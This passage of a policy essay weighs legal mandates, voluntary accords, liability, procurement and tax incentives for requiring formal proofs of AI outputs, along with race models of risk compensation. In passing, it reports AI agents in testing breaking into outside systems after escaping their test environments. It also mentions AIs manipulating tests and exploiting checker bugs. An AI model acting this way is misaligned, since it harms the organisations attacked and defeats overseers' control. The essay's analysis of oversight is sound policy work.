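Their model also produces the opposite problem. When tests reveal little, a firm may hold back so that its rival's customers discover the faults for it, and a compulsory delay would not fix that. But if the possible damage is very large, society does best when neither firm deploys in the first period, provided later benefits aren't valued much more than earlier ones.

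### Tegmark and Omohundro's case for compulsory proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue for the most ambitious kind of mandate. They compare it with drug regulation in the United States, where a company must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug. The developer of a potentially harmful AI would likewise have to prove that the system met agreed safety standards. But enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require makers of powerful hardware to build chips that won't run any code without a valid proof, so a company couldn't break the rule and simply pay the fine.

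They argue that because a computer has a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate any safety property for which no proof exists, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. A hostile AI can manipulate tests and human judgement, the alternatives to proof, but it cannot prove a false theorem.

The first step holds for an exact model of a finite machine, but that doesn't mean anyone can find the proof. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write a proof that checked them one by one. A safe system may have no proof of manageable length, and a mandate would then ban it along with the dangerous ones.

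Others doubted that such proofs were possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a provably safe general AI would need an infeasible amount of computing and pointed out that a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. The paper also includes the view that proving any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. The 2026 proofs about Signal's machine code show that this view was too pessimistic about software, though it may still be right about how a large neural network will behave in the world.

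Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. They expected AI to discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs, so most powerful systems people deployed would not be neural networks. Developers haven't taken this approach. Today's language models couldn't run on a chip that required proofs about their behaviour. Requiring proofs only about the surrounding software would let the models' advice through without proof.

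Existing chips would also take years to replace. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, and every chip sold from next January has the lock. Chips without it would still provide half of all computing power after one year and an eighth after three. The locks would also have to withstand tampering by the chips' owners. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's cryptographic keys, but they acknowledge that attackers could deliberately trigger these sensors to disable the machines.

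### Mandates for a few dangerous uses

A narrower law could require proofs only where a failure would be very harmful and someone can write an adequate specification. Tegmark and Omohundro would themselves start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, and then move to AI chips and the factories that make them.

The economics favour starting with a small number of high-harm outputs. Suppose 1,000 AI outputs together cause expected harm of 500, and a gate costs 1 per output and prevents 90 per cent of the harm. Gating everything would prevent harm of 450 at a cost of 1,000. If 20 of the outputs account for 30 per cent of the harm, gating only those would prevent harm of 135 at a cost of 20.

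DNA synthesis machines are a good candidate for a legal mandate, because a proof can show that a machine rejects every sequence on an official list. The mandate would bind a limited number of manufacturers and would work whichever AI had designed the sequence. Software that separates customers in a cloud data centre is another candidate, since Amazon has already verified much of its own. Mandates like these would cover only a small part of what AI does and would miss dangers that nobody had listed.

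### What existing rules say about proof

Aviation regulators have the most experience of accepting proofs. Airlines can't fly a passenger aircraft until it is certified, and the makers of its software usually follow a standard called DO-178C. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reported that verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development. A December 2011 supplement to the standard, DO-333, lets developers replace some of the tests with formal proof.

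Neither the US aviation regulator (FAA) nor its European counterpart (EASA) requires proofs. The FAA's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) presents the standard as one acceptable way to meet the law. The standard's formal methods supplement applies only to developers who choose those methods, and they can't use it without the main standard. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) also permits other methods if they give an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves them.

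Airbus has used proofs this way on the A380, the A350 and the A400M. An engineer writes a contract for each function, stating what must be true before and after the function runs, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies it. Moy and Ledinot report that this took less effort overall than testing the functions one by one, mainly because the company could rerun the proofs whenever the code changed. So a rule that credits proofs without requiring them can be enough to get developers to use them when the law already requires costly testing.

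DO-333 also requires much more than a proof that a checker accepts. The developer must justify every assumption about the environment, such as the range of values a sensor can send, and show that the requirements specify an output for every input. The developer must also look for code that serves no stated purpose and, if the proof concerns source code, show that the property still holds after compilation. These duties cover much of the trusted base, and a law on proof gates could copy them. But Moy and Ledinot warn that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement.

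The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, go further. They have seven levels of assurance. Level 6 requires a formal model of the product's security policy. Level 7 also requires formal specifications of its interfaces and high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond, but no proof about the code. Vendors choose the level unless a buyer or another law sets one, so almost any company can avoid the proof requirement.

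The EU AI Act doesn't mention formal proof. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. A proof could be part of the evidence that a developer has met these requirements. Under Article 40, a system that follows an official European standard counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers, so a future standard could accept proofs as evidence, as DO-333 does.

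California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't mention proof either, but it requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state can therefore fine a developer that promises a proof gate in its plan and then doesn't use one, though the developer may change the plan if it publishes its reasons. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar.

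| Rule | Who must follow it | What it does with formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 | Makers of aircraft software who choose formal methods | Credits it in place of some tests |
| Common Criteria, levels 6 and 7 | Vendors who choose these levels or whose customers insist | Demands formal models, and at level 7 a proof about the design |
| EU AI Act | Developers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models sold in the EU | Ignores it, but a standard could credit it |
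| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Ignores it, unless a developer promises it |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 2027 | Ignores it, unless a developer promises it |

None of these laws requires a proof gate for AI outputs. Even if SB 53 did, its fines would be a weak deterrent because they are at most 1 million dollars per violation. A developer that would lose 50 million dollars in sales from a two-week delay would save money by skipping the gate and paying the fine. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or up to 600 million euros for a company with revenue of 20 billion euros.

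### The White House Accord

The US government has so far preferred promises to requirements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls on its models during training and deployment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

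The accord had no dates at first. The companies accepted some in December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold the first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

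Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The commitments remain voluntary, although the accord allows that laws may follow. The accord can reduce the rival penalty only to the extent that each company trusts the other five to keep their commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, have not signed.

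A company could still count a proof gate among its technical controls. Proofs are well suited to the accord's aim that companies ensure their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. A specification can list the computers a model in testing may contact. An auditor could then rerun the proofs instead of relying on the company's description of its controls. Proofs would help much less with the biological and chemical risks that the accord also covers.

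A second voluntary arrangement gives the government early access to some models. Under an executive order of 2 June, officials get up to 30 days with a covered model before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Three months later the framework for these reviews was still secret, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Developers can hardly trust that their rivals face the same checks while the rules are secret.

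### Why proofs suit enforcement

A regulator that inspects a developer's tests has to ask who ran them, which cases they left out and whether the results are complete. If it gets a proof instead, the regulator can run the checker itself without trusting whoever wrote the proof. The checker can be very small, like the one Tegmark and Omohundro mention for the proof language Metamath, which has 300 lines of Python.

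The regulator also needs to know what the proof assumes. In the certificates Koomullil designed for AI outputs, Lean prints every axiom that a result depends on. The list separates the standard axioms of the logic from cryptographic assumptions and from judgements by people or AI models, such as whether a passage supports a claim. A regulator who accepts the proof can still refuse the certificate if they reject one of those judgements. An inspector reading an ordinary safety report might never discover that it relied on such a judgement.

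Cheap checking makes random inspections effective. Suppose a developer skips the gate for 1 per cent of its outputs, and a regulator picks 300 of them at random and asks for the proofs. The chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

At 100 milliseconds per proof, the checking takes 30 seconds. The main difficulty is getting an unbiased sample, because a developer that keeps the records can leave out the ungated outputs. The regulator would have to collect outputs from customers or require logs that the developer can't alter.

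The regulator must also make sure that the program in the proof is the one customers use. For installed software, it can compare the two programs' digital fingerprints. For an AI service on the developer's own servers, it would need access to the servers or to sealed hardware that reports what is running. Rivals trying to check each other face the same problem, and they normally can't see the code a proof describes because it is a trade secret. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a valid proof exists without revealing its contents, could in principle solve the secrecy problem, but it would take more computing.

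Some proofs are also too large to inspect quickly, like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that needed a borrowed 96-core machine. Rechecking a proof doesn't show a regulator whether the specification is strong enough, so a developer could satisfy the law by meeting a weak one. A mandate would therefore need rules for who writes or approves the specifications.

### Developers beyond the law's reach

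A national law can bind foreign companies when they sell to the country's residents, as the EU AI Act and drug regulation do. Such a law protects local developers at home from competitors that don't prove their outputs. If it applies only to local sales, local developers can still compete on equal terms abroad. But it doesn't stop a foreign model from attacking the country's computers or helping someone there whose access the authorities haven't noticed.

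Governments also worry that strict rules will put their own companies at a disadvantage. Choi and colleagues point to the US AI Action Plan, which aims to remove "red tape and burdensome regulation", and to the European Commission's proposal to delay parts of the AI Act until 2027. They think the United States and China may need to cooperate to avoid a global race to the bottom, as the Americans and Soviets did over nuclear weapons. Proofs might make a treaty between the two countries easier to verify, because each side could run its own checker. Inspectors would still need to confirm which programs each country was running, probably in data centres it considers secret.

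Even if every developer obeys a mandate, it won't control models whose weights anyone can download. A developer may release such a model with a gate, but a user can delete the gate from the software. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that people leaked one of Meta's models within a week of its release to researchers. They want locks on chips to close this gap. Without those locks, a mandate has to require proofs from the laboratories, banks and power companies that a misused model might target.

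Choi and colleagues nevertheless recommend public support for open models, because cheap alternatives reduce the advantage of being first and give developers less reason to rush. Both arguments seem right, and which matters more depends on the harm. If the danger is a hurried release of faulty business software, open models may help by slowing the race. If the danger is that models help people work with pathogens, it probably matters more that nobody can withdraw an open model.

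### Harm before release, and rules that fall behind

A law covering only released products would have missed some of the worst incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. Mascellino reports that Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems in four cases after reaching the internet from test environments, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. SB 53 does cover internal use to some extent, because large developers must submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use to the state.

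A mandate could cover these cases if it applied whenever an AI's action left the developer's network, whether or not the AI had been released. This duty would be fairly narrow, since the gate would only have to control outside connections. The mandate wouldn't cover what a model does inside the company, such as changing its successor's code. Developers would resist having to provide proofs at every step of their research more than at release, because a lead in research may decide the race.

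The history of DO-333 suggests how slowly rules adapt. Airbus began moving formal verification into its engineering teams in 2001. It used proofs to certify the A380 under the old standard, which recognised formal methods only as an "alternative method", and according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), persuading the authorities was not easy. A group began work on the DO-333 supplement in 2005, and it appeared at the end of 2011. Developers could then use proofs without first justifying them as an alternative, as NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains. Even then, NASA's *DO 333 case studies* expected companies to need more guidance.

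AI would change a great deal in ten years, and parts of a proof gate can become obsolete much faster. If a law had named the version of Lean that contained the kernel bug of July 2026, everyone would have had to keep using a faulty checker after Lean's developers fixed the bug. Legislators can avoid this by writing the duty to provide proofs into the law and letting a technical body approve specifications and checkers. That body would need the power to withdraw approval within hours. It would also need experts, whom AI companies could easily hire away by paying them more. It would hear mostly from the companies it regulates, and Tegmark and Omohundro warn that companies have become good at capturing their regulators.

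### Liability and public procurement

Legislators could leave developers free to choose their safeguards and make them pay more of the damage instead. This would help most where a court can trace the harm to one company. Choi and colleagues calculate how much of the harm a firm should bear if the aim is to make it deploy when society would want it to. The share is

profit / (profit + benefit to consumers).

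If consumers gain three times as much from a product as the firm does, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. Full liability would be too strict, because a firm that gets a quarter of the benefit but pays for all the harm would hold back some products that are worth their risk.

This rule makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm may still rush to beat the other. Higher liability can also stop that rush. In the earlier example, raising what a firm pays for an unsafe product from 100 to 150 would make both firms test first. But that increase would discourage some worthwhile releases, and a firm can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the firm is worth.

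A tax on expected harm has a different problem. Choi and colleagues cite a finding by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that such a tax falls short because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks. A proof would reduce this information gap for the harms its specification covers. Courts or tax officials could charge less to a developer that supplied one, provided someone independent had approved the specification.

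Governments can also choose to buy only software that passes a proof gate. A company that skips the gate then can't win the contract by being faster, so companies that use it aren't at a competitive disadvantage for those sales. No company has to take part, and officials can write specifications for programs they know well. A developer that has paid for a proof may also sell the same verified program to other customers.

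But a supplier can keep a verified version for the state and sell an ungated one to everyone else. Procurement is therefore most useful for components that many customers share, such as encryption libraries, and has little effect on a chatbot used by the public. A vendor that pays for a proof at level 7 also can't count on its certificate being accepted everywhere, because most countries in the Common Criteria agreement accept each other's certificates only up to level 2 or for certain standard product types.

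### Tax incentives

In *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel look for an AI safety policy that is politically feasible despite competition with China. They write that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies collect the rewards and leave the worst risks to society. Direct rules face resistance because people think such rules would hold back only American firms. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel therefore propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety.

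The credit would pay for provers, libraries of lemmas and shared specifications, which would lower the direct cost of a gate but not the rival penalty. A developer that feared losing customers might therefore take the money and still release its outputs ungated. The consumer incentives could do more, because they give customers a reason to stay with the slower, safer product. They would work only if they covered the amount by which the direct cost and rival penalty together exceed the developer's private benefit, and the government would have to keep paying them. A mandate could achieve the same result at little public expense where rivalry is the only obstacle.

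Taking back tax benefits requires a test of which developers are unsafe. A tax office could easily check whether a developer has a valid proof, but that test would tempt developers to prove very little. Losing tax benefits is also a weak threat to a start-up with no profits and few benefits to lose. Still, a country can introduce tax incentives alone without making its own developers less competitive, which is a clear advantage over a mandate.

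### Agreements between firms

Where rivalry is the only obstacle, developers could also agree among themselves to use proof gates, and they could do so much faster than a legislature could act. But the law may stand in the way of such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

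Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A joint standard for proofs would probably be easier to defend under antitrust law than a joint pause. US courts usually weigh a product standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat a plain agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its benefits. A standard that defines the property a payment agent must satisfy leaves each company free to meet it as fast as it can. A standard that set a minimum delay before release, or that small developers couldn't afford to meet, would look more like a cartel agreement.

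The six signatories of the White House Accord could draft such a standard at the regular meetings on best practices they agreed to hold. Government encouragement doesn't by itself protect them from an antitrust suit. They would also still face competition from developers outside the group, and if customers could easily switch to one of those, each signatory would again have a reason to drop the gate.

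## How cheap proofs could change the race itself

A law or an agreement can spread the burden of a proof requirement evenly across rivals. If proofs become easy enough to produce, the requirement may speed up some kinds of work for developers that follow it. Easier proofs could also make the race more dangerous, because developers may release more when each release seems safer, and because an AI system that is good at finding proofs is also useful for building stronger AI.

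### When the gate speeds up the work

If a proof can replace human review, agents can keep working overnight. Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, worked this way in the project behind *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directing five long-running Claude agents for five weeks on ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents spent most of that time on number theory, then built a compiler, a task scheduler, and a processor design in the last seven days. Hickey read the theorem statements and made the main design decisions, but read no proofs and wrote none of the hardware code.

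The agents produced more than 320,000 lines of Lean for the mathematics alone. About 43 per cent of the changes to it came during stretches of at least an hour without input from Hickey. Lean's kernel and the agents' checks on one another caught about 250 errors in two weeks, including faulty theorem statements, and no incorrect proof got into the record. Hickey still worked about 37 hours in the final 4.9 days, or nearly eight hours a day.

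Nobody gave the same agents the same project without proofs, so we can't tell from these figures whether the proofs saved time. Hickey tried to measure the overhead of verification relative to the other work, but withdrew the result the same day because the ratio changed 52-fold between runs. In one of the three runs, the overhead was between 10 and 100 times. This evidence only weakly supports the conclusion that verification is now "not only economical but essential to productivity".

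The proofs also cover only part of the processor. In the first design Hickey submitted for manufacture, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from designs checked in Lean, and agents wrote the other 614 directly in a hardware language. The chip doesn't exist yet, and the manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

The verified compression program lean-zip is a simpler case, because its main specification stays the same however agents rewrite the code. De Moura told The Peterman Post that a colleague, Kim Morrison, had an AI translate an existing C library into Lean, pass the library's tests and complete the proof in a week. He said he would have called this impossible six months earlier. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 sessions of Claude Code and about 650 merged changes. If the specification had taken 40 hours to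 write (an invented figure), that would be less than four minutes per merged change.

The agents beat a Rust program in the benchmark that Lorica cites, and they also seem to have kept the code sound. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test in which 105 million runs found no memory errors in the program itself. The test did find two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

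*FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026) gives a more extreme example. FizzBuzz is a counting game that programmers use as an exercise, and some compete to print its output as fast as possible. Gopinathan's agents wrote a program in 1,053 lines of assembly code, with a Lean theorem covering every byte it prints. The program's slowest run reached 334 gigabytes a second. The fastest program written by a person had held the record at 224 gigabytes a second on older hardware, and it was also slower than the agents' program on the new machine.

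Both programs are fast, but agents can speed up code without proofs too. *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026) reports gains of 2 to 20 times from agents that worked under other constraints. Speed on a benchmark also may not carry over to ordinary use, and a proof of correctness wouldn't reveal the difference. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu let an agent spend a month on a program that searches text for patterns. The program became 1.4 times as fast as a leading Rust library on the benchmark the agent could see, but on another set of tests it was 10 times slower, and some searches took too long to finish.

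A proper test would give agents the same program twice, once with a proof required for every change and once with only tests. It would compare the speed on benchmarks the agents hadn't seen, the remaining bugs and the hours of human work. None of these projects ran such a test. The mechanism is still plausible, because an agent can safely try a strange optimisation if a checker will reject it when it fails.

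If the effect is general, the safety tax is negative for such work, and the developer that skips the gate falls behind. In the two-firm game with a direct cost of 2 and a private benefit of 3, if the rival penalty of 4 turned into a gain of 1, a firm that gated alone would earn 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, so it would gate without a law or an agreement. This could happen with compression, encryption and databases, where people rewrite the code many times but seldom change what it should do. As with savings on human review, new features would benefit much less.

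### When safer outputs raise total risk

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel or even outweigh a safeguard's benefit. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyzes when this happens in a race between two states for a risky technology.

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every round it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At level 3 the technology is safe and certain to work. Before that, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or (at level 2) use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A disaster gives both states a utility of −1, losing the race gives −e, where e is between 0 and 1, and winning gives 0.

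In one example, e is 0.3 and a state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up in each round. The weaker version causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time and fails harmlessly half the time. The powerful version at level 2 fails harmlessly only 5 per cent of the time and causes a disaster with probability d.

Suppose both states are at level 2 and both use the weaker version. Adding up the chances of disaster and defeat over all future rounds gives each state an expected loss of about 0.22. If one of them switches to the powerful version, it nearly always ends the race at once, and its expected loss is about d + 0.01. It therefore switches when

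d + 0.01 < 0.22, or d < 0.21.

Stafford and colleagues put this threshold at about 20 per cent. Below a second threshold of about 17 per cent, even the trailing state uses its best technology. The table shows what the model implies for a race that starts with one state at level 2 and the other at level 1, if they settle on the safest behaviour that neither would want to abandon.

| Disaster risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
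|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, then use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version, and both use the powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use their most powerful version | 17% |
| 6% | Both always use their most powerful version | 6% |

Reducing the powerful version's risk from 25 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster. Even if its risk falls to 6 per cent, the race is more dangerous than when the powerful version was so risky that nobody used it.

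The same logic applies to a developer that releases many outputs. Its total expected harm is the number of deployments multiplied by the expected harm from each one. A safeguard therefore raises the total if deployments grow by a larger factor than the harm per deployment shrinks. Suppose a developer makes 100 deployments a year, each with an expected harm of 2. If a gate halves the expected harm per deployment and the developer responds by tripling its deployments, total expected harm rises from 200 to 300 a year.

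A flawless gate could produce this result. If gated outputs cause half the total harm and the gate prevents all of that half, the harm per deployment halves. The remaining 300 then comes entirely from outputs the gate doesn't cover, such as a chatbot's advice.

There are several conditions under which a safety improvement doesn't backfire:

- Developers already use the most powerful systems they have. In the model, every further cut in d below 17 per cent lowers the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when the rivals are more hostile, because they were taking the risk anyway.
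- Demand is limited. A bank won't make three times as many payments because its payment software has a proof.
- The improvement is very large. If deployments triple, the gate has to remove more than two thirds of the harm from each one.
- The improvement applies to a less powerful system. Stafford and colleagues suggest that this could encourage rivals to use that system instead.

Developers also don't respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks if the harm it prevents never worried them. If a company pays nothing when its AI leaks strangers' records, fewer leaks give it no reason to release more. The increase in risk-taking should be largest where fear of its own losses or a public scandal still keeps a developer from, for example, letting agents run a power grid unattended.

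A developer decides how much to deploy based on the risk it believes it is taking, so a vacuous proof could be worse than no proof. If a weak specification prevents only 10 per cent of the harm, but managers think it prevents half and triple their deployments, expected harm rises to 2.7 times its earlier level. Nobody has measured how AI developers respond to proofs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

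### Provers as a source of capability

Developers can use a proof checker to train AI as well as to screen its outputs. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A checker scores proofs automatically, whereas essays may need a human grader, so a developer can run millions of proof attempts without paying anyone to grade them. A Google DeepMind team used reinforcement learning on formal proofs for olympiad mathematics and published the method in *Nature* in 2025.

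Better verification tools also help train AI provers. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, argues that better automation makes proofs shorter, and that shorter proofs are better training data. A widely used gate would add more training data, because each gated output leaves behind a specification, some failed attempts and a working proof. A developer with many customers could collect more of this data than a small one, if its contracts allowed it.

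It is less clear how much this would speed up AI research in general. Ordinary coding agents have become good provers, which suggests that proofs, mathematics and programming draw on many of the same skills. But a checker can't reward a good choice of experiment or a sensible guess about what customers want. It would also reward a proof of a useless statement, or one that exploits a bug in the checker. Gains are most likely in the parts of AI research that have exact answers, such as making a training program faster without changing its results.

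Strong provers probably favour the leading developers, because those companies can use their best models before anyone else. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic used an internal research model to write its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take several years. If every developer had to supply proofs, one with an unreleased prover might need ten minutes for a proof that took its rivals an hour. The requirement would then widen the leader's advantage, even if it was meant to equalise the burden.

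A wider gap could make the others less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind gambles if losing would be very bad for it and it still has a fair chance of winning with its inferior technology. But if it is too far behind to win, it gives up, and the race becomes safer.

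Cheap access to provers would reduce the leader's advantage in meeting a proof requirement. The price of proofs has already fallen far enough for Anthropic to verify code in 123 libraries, but low prices alone don't guarantee equal access. A smaller developer may have to send its unreleased code and specifications to a competitor that runs the prover, and rely on that competitor to keep selling the service. Provers that developers can download and run themselves would avoid both problems.

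Cheap access to provers seems a good way to keep gates from favouring the leaders, but it is doubtful whether it would slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models laboratories that choose how much computing to spend on research. In the model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. But renting a prover doesn't reveal how its owner trained it, so the owner can still get ahead. Cheap provers might also help new companies join the race, and in the model each laboratory races harder when it has more rivals.

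### Decisions that an output gate doesn't touch

A gate on released outputs leaves a developer free to decide how fast to train stronger models, what kind of system to build, and when to start using a model internally. A company could prove every program it sells while using an unreleased model to design that model's successor. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were decisions about training and internal use, which a gate on its products would not have required.

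The speed of training may matter more than anything a gate controls. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing each could spend on research, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent. If they instead had to spend 25 per cent of their computing on safety, up from 5 per cent, but could still race, the chance would be 53.6 per cent.

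On these figures, a gate that left the pace unchanged would have to remove about 97 per cent of the danger at every moment to match the common rule. In the earlier formula, e × s would have to be 0.97, so even a perfect gate would need to cover outputs responsible for 97 per cent of the expected harm. The 75 per cent starting risk is an assumption, not an estimate, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a lower starting risk, a gate would have less to remove. But gates, like audits and safety spending, would not slow the laboratories in this model, because each laboratory would still gain as much as before from arriving first.

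Supporters of gates can reply that AI systems now write much of the code that laboratories use for research, and that this code is also an output. A laboratory could refuse to run any AI-written change to its infrastructure without a proof. It could require, for example, that:

- a training job contacts only the computers on an approved list;
- an agent can't change the records of its own evaluation;
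- a job stops when an operator orders it to stop.

This reply is strong for internal use, because the properties to be proved concern software and one specification can cover thousands of changes. A gate on internal use would also protect against harm that occurs before release, which a gate on products misses.

The reply works less well for the choice of what to build. Training code can meet its specification and still produce a model that deceives people, because nobody knows how to specify "no deception" as a property of the code. Requiring proofs for research code could even speed up the race. If proofs let agents optimise training software as freely as they optimised lean-zip, laboratories would get more research from the same chips. Doubling the effective computing for research would shorten the 18 months to about 14, according to the formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed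 of Frontier AI*.

A gate could also help enforce a limit on speed. Its specification might cap the computing that a training run may use, and the laboratory could then start only runs proven to stay within the cap. Regulators or the laboratories would first have to agree on the cap, and they would need a way to detect runs on computers outside the gate.
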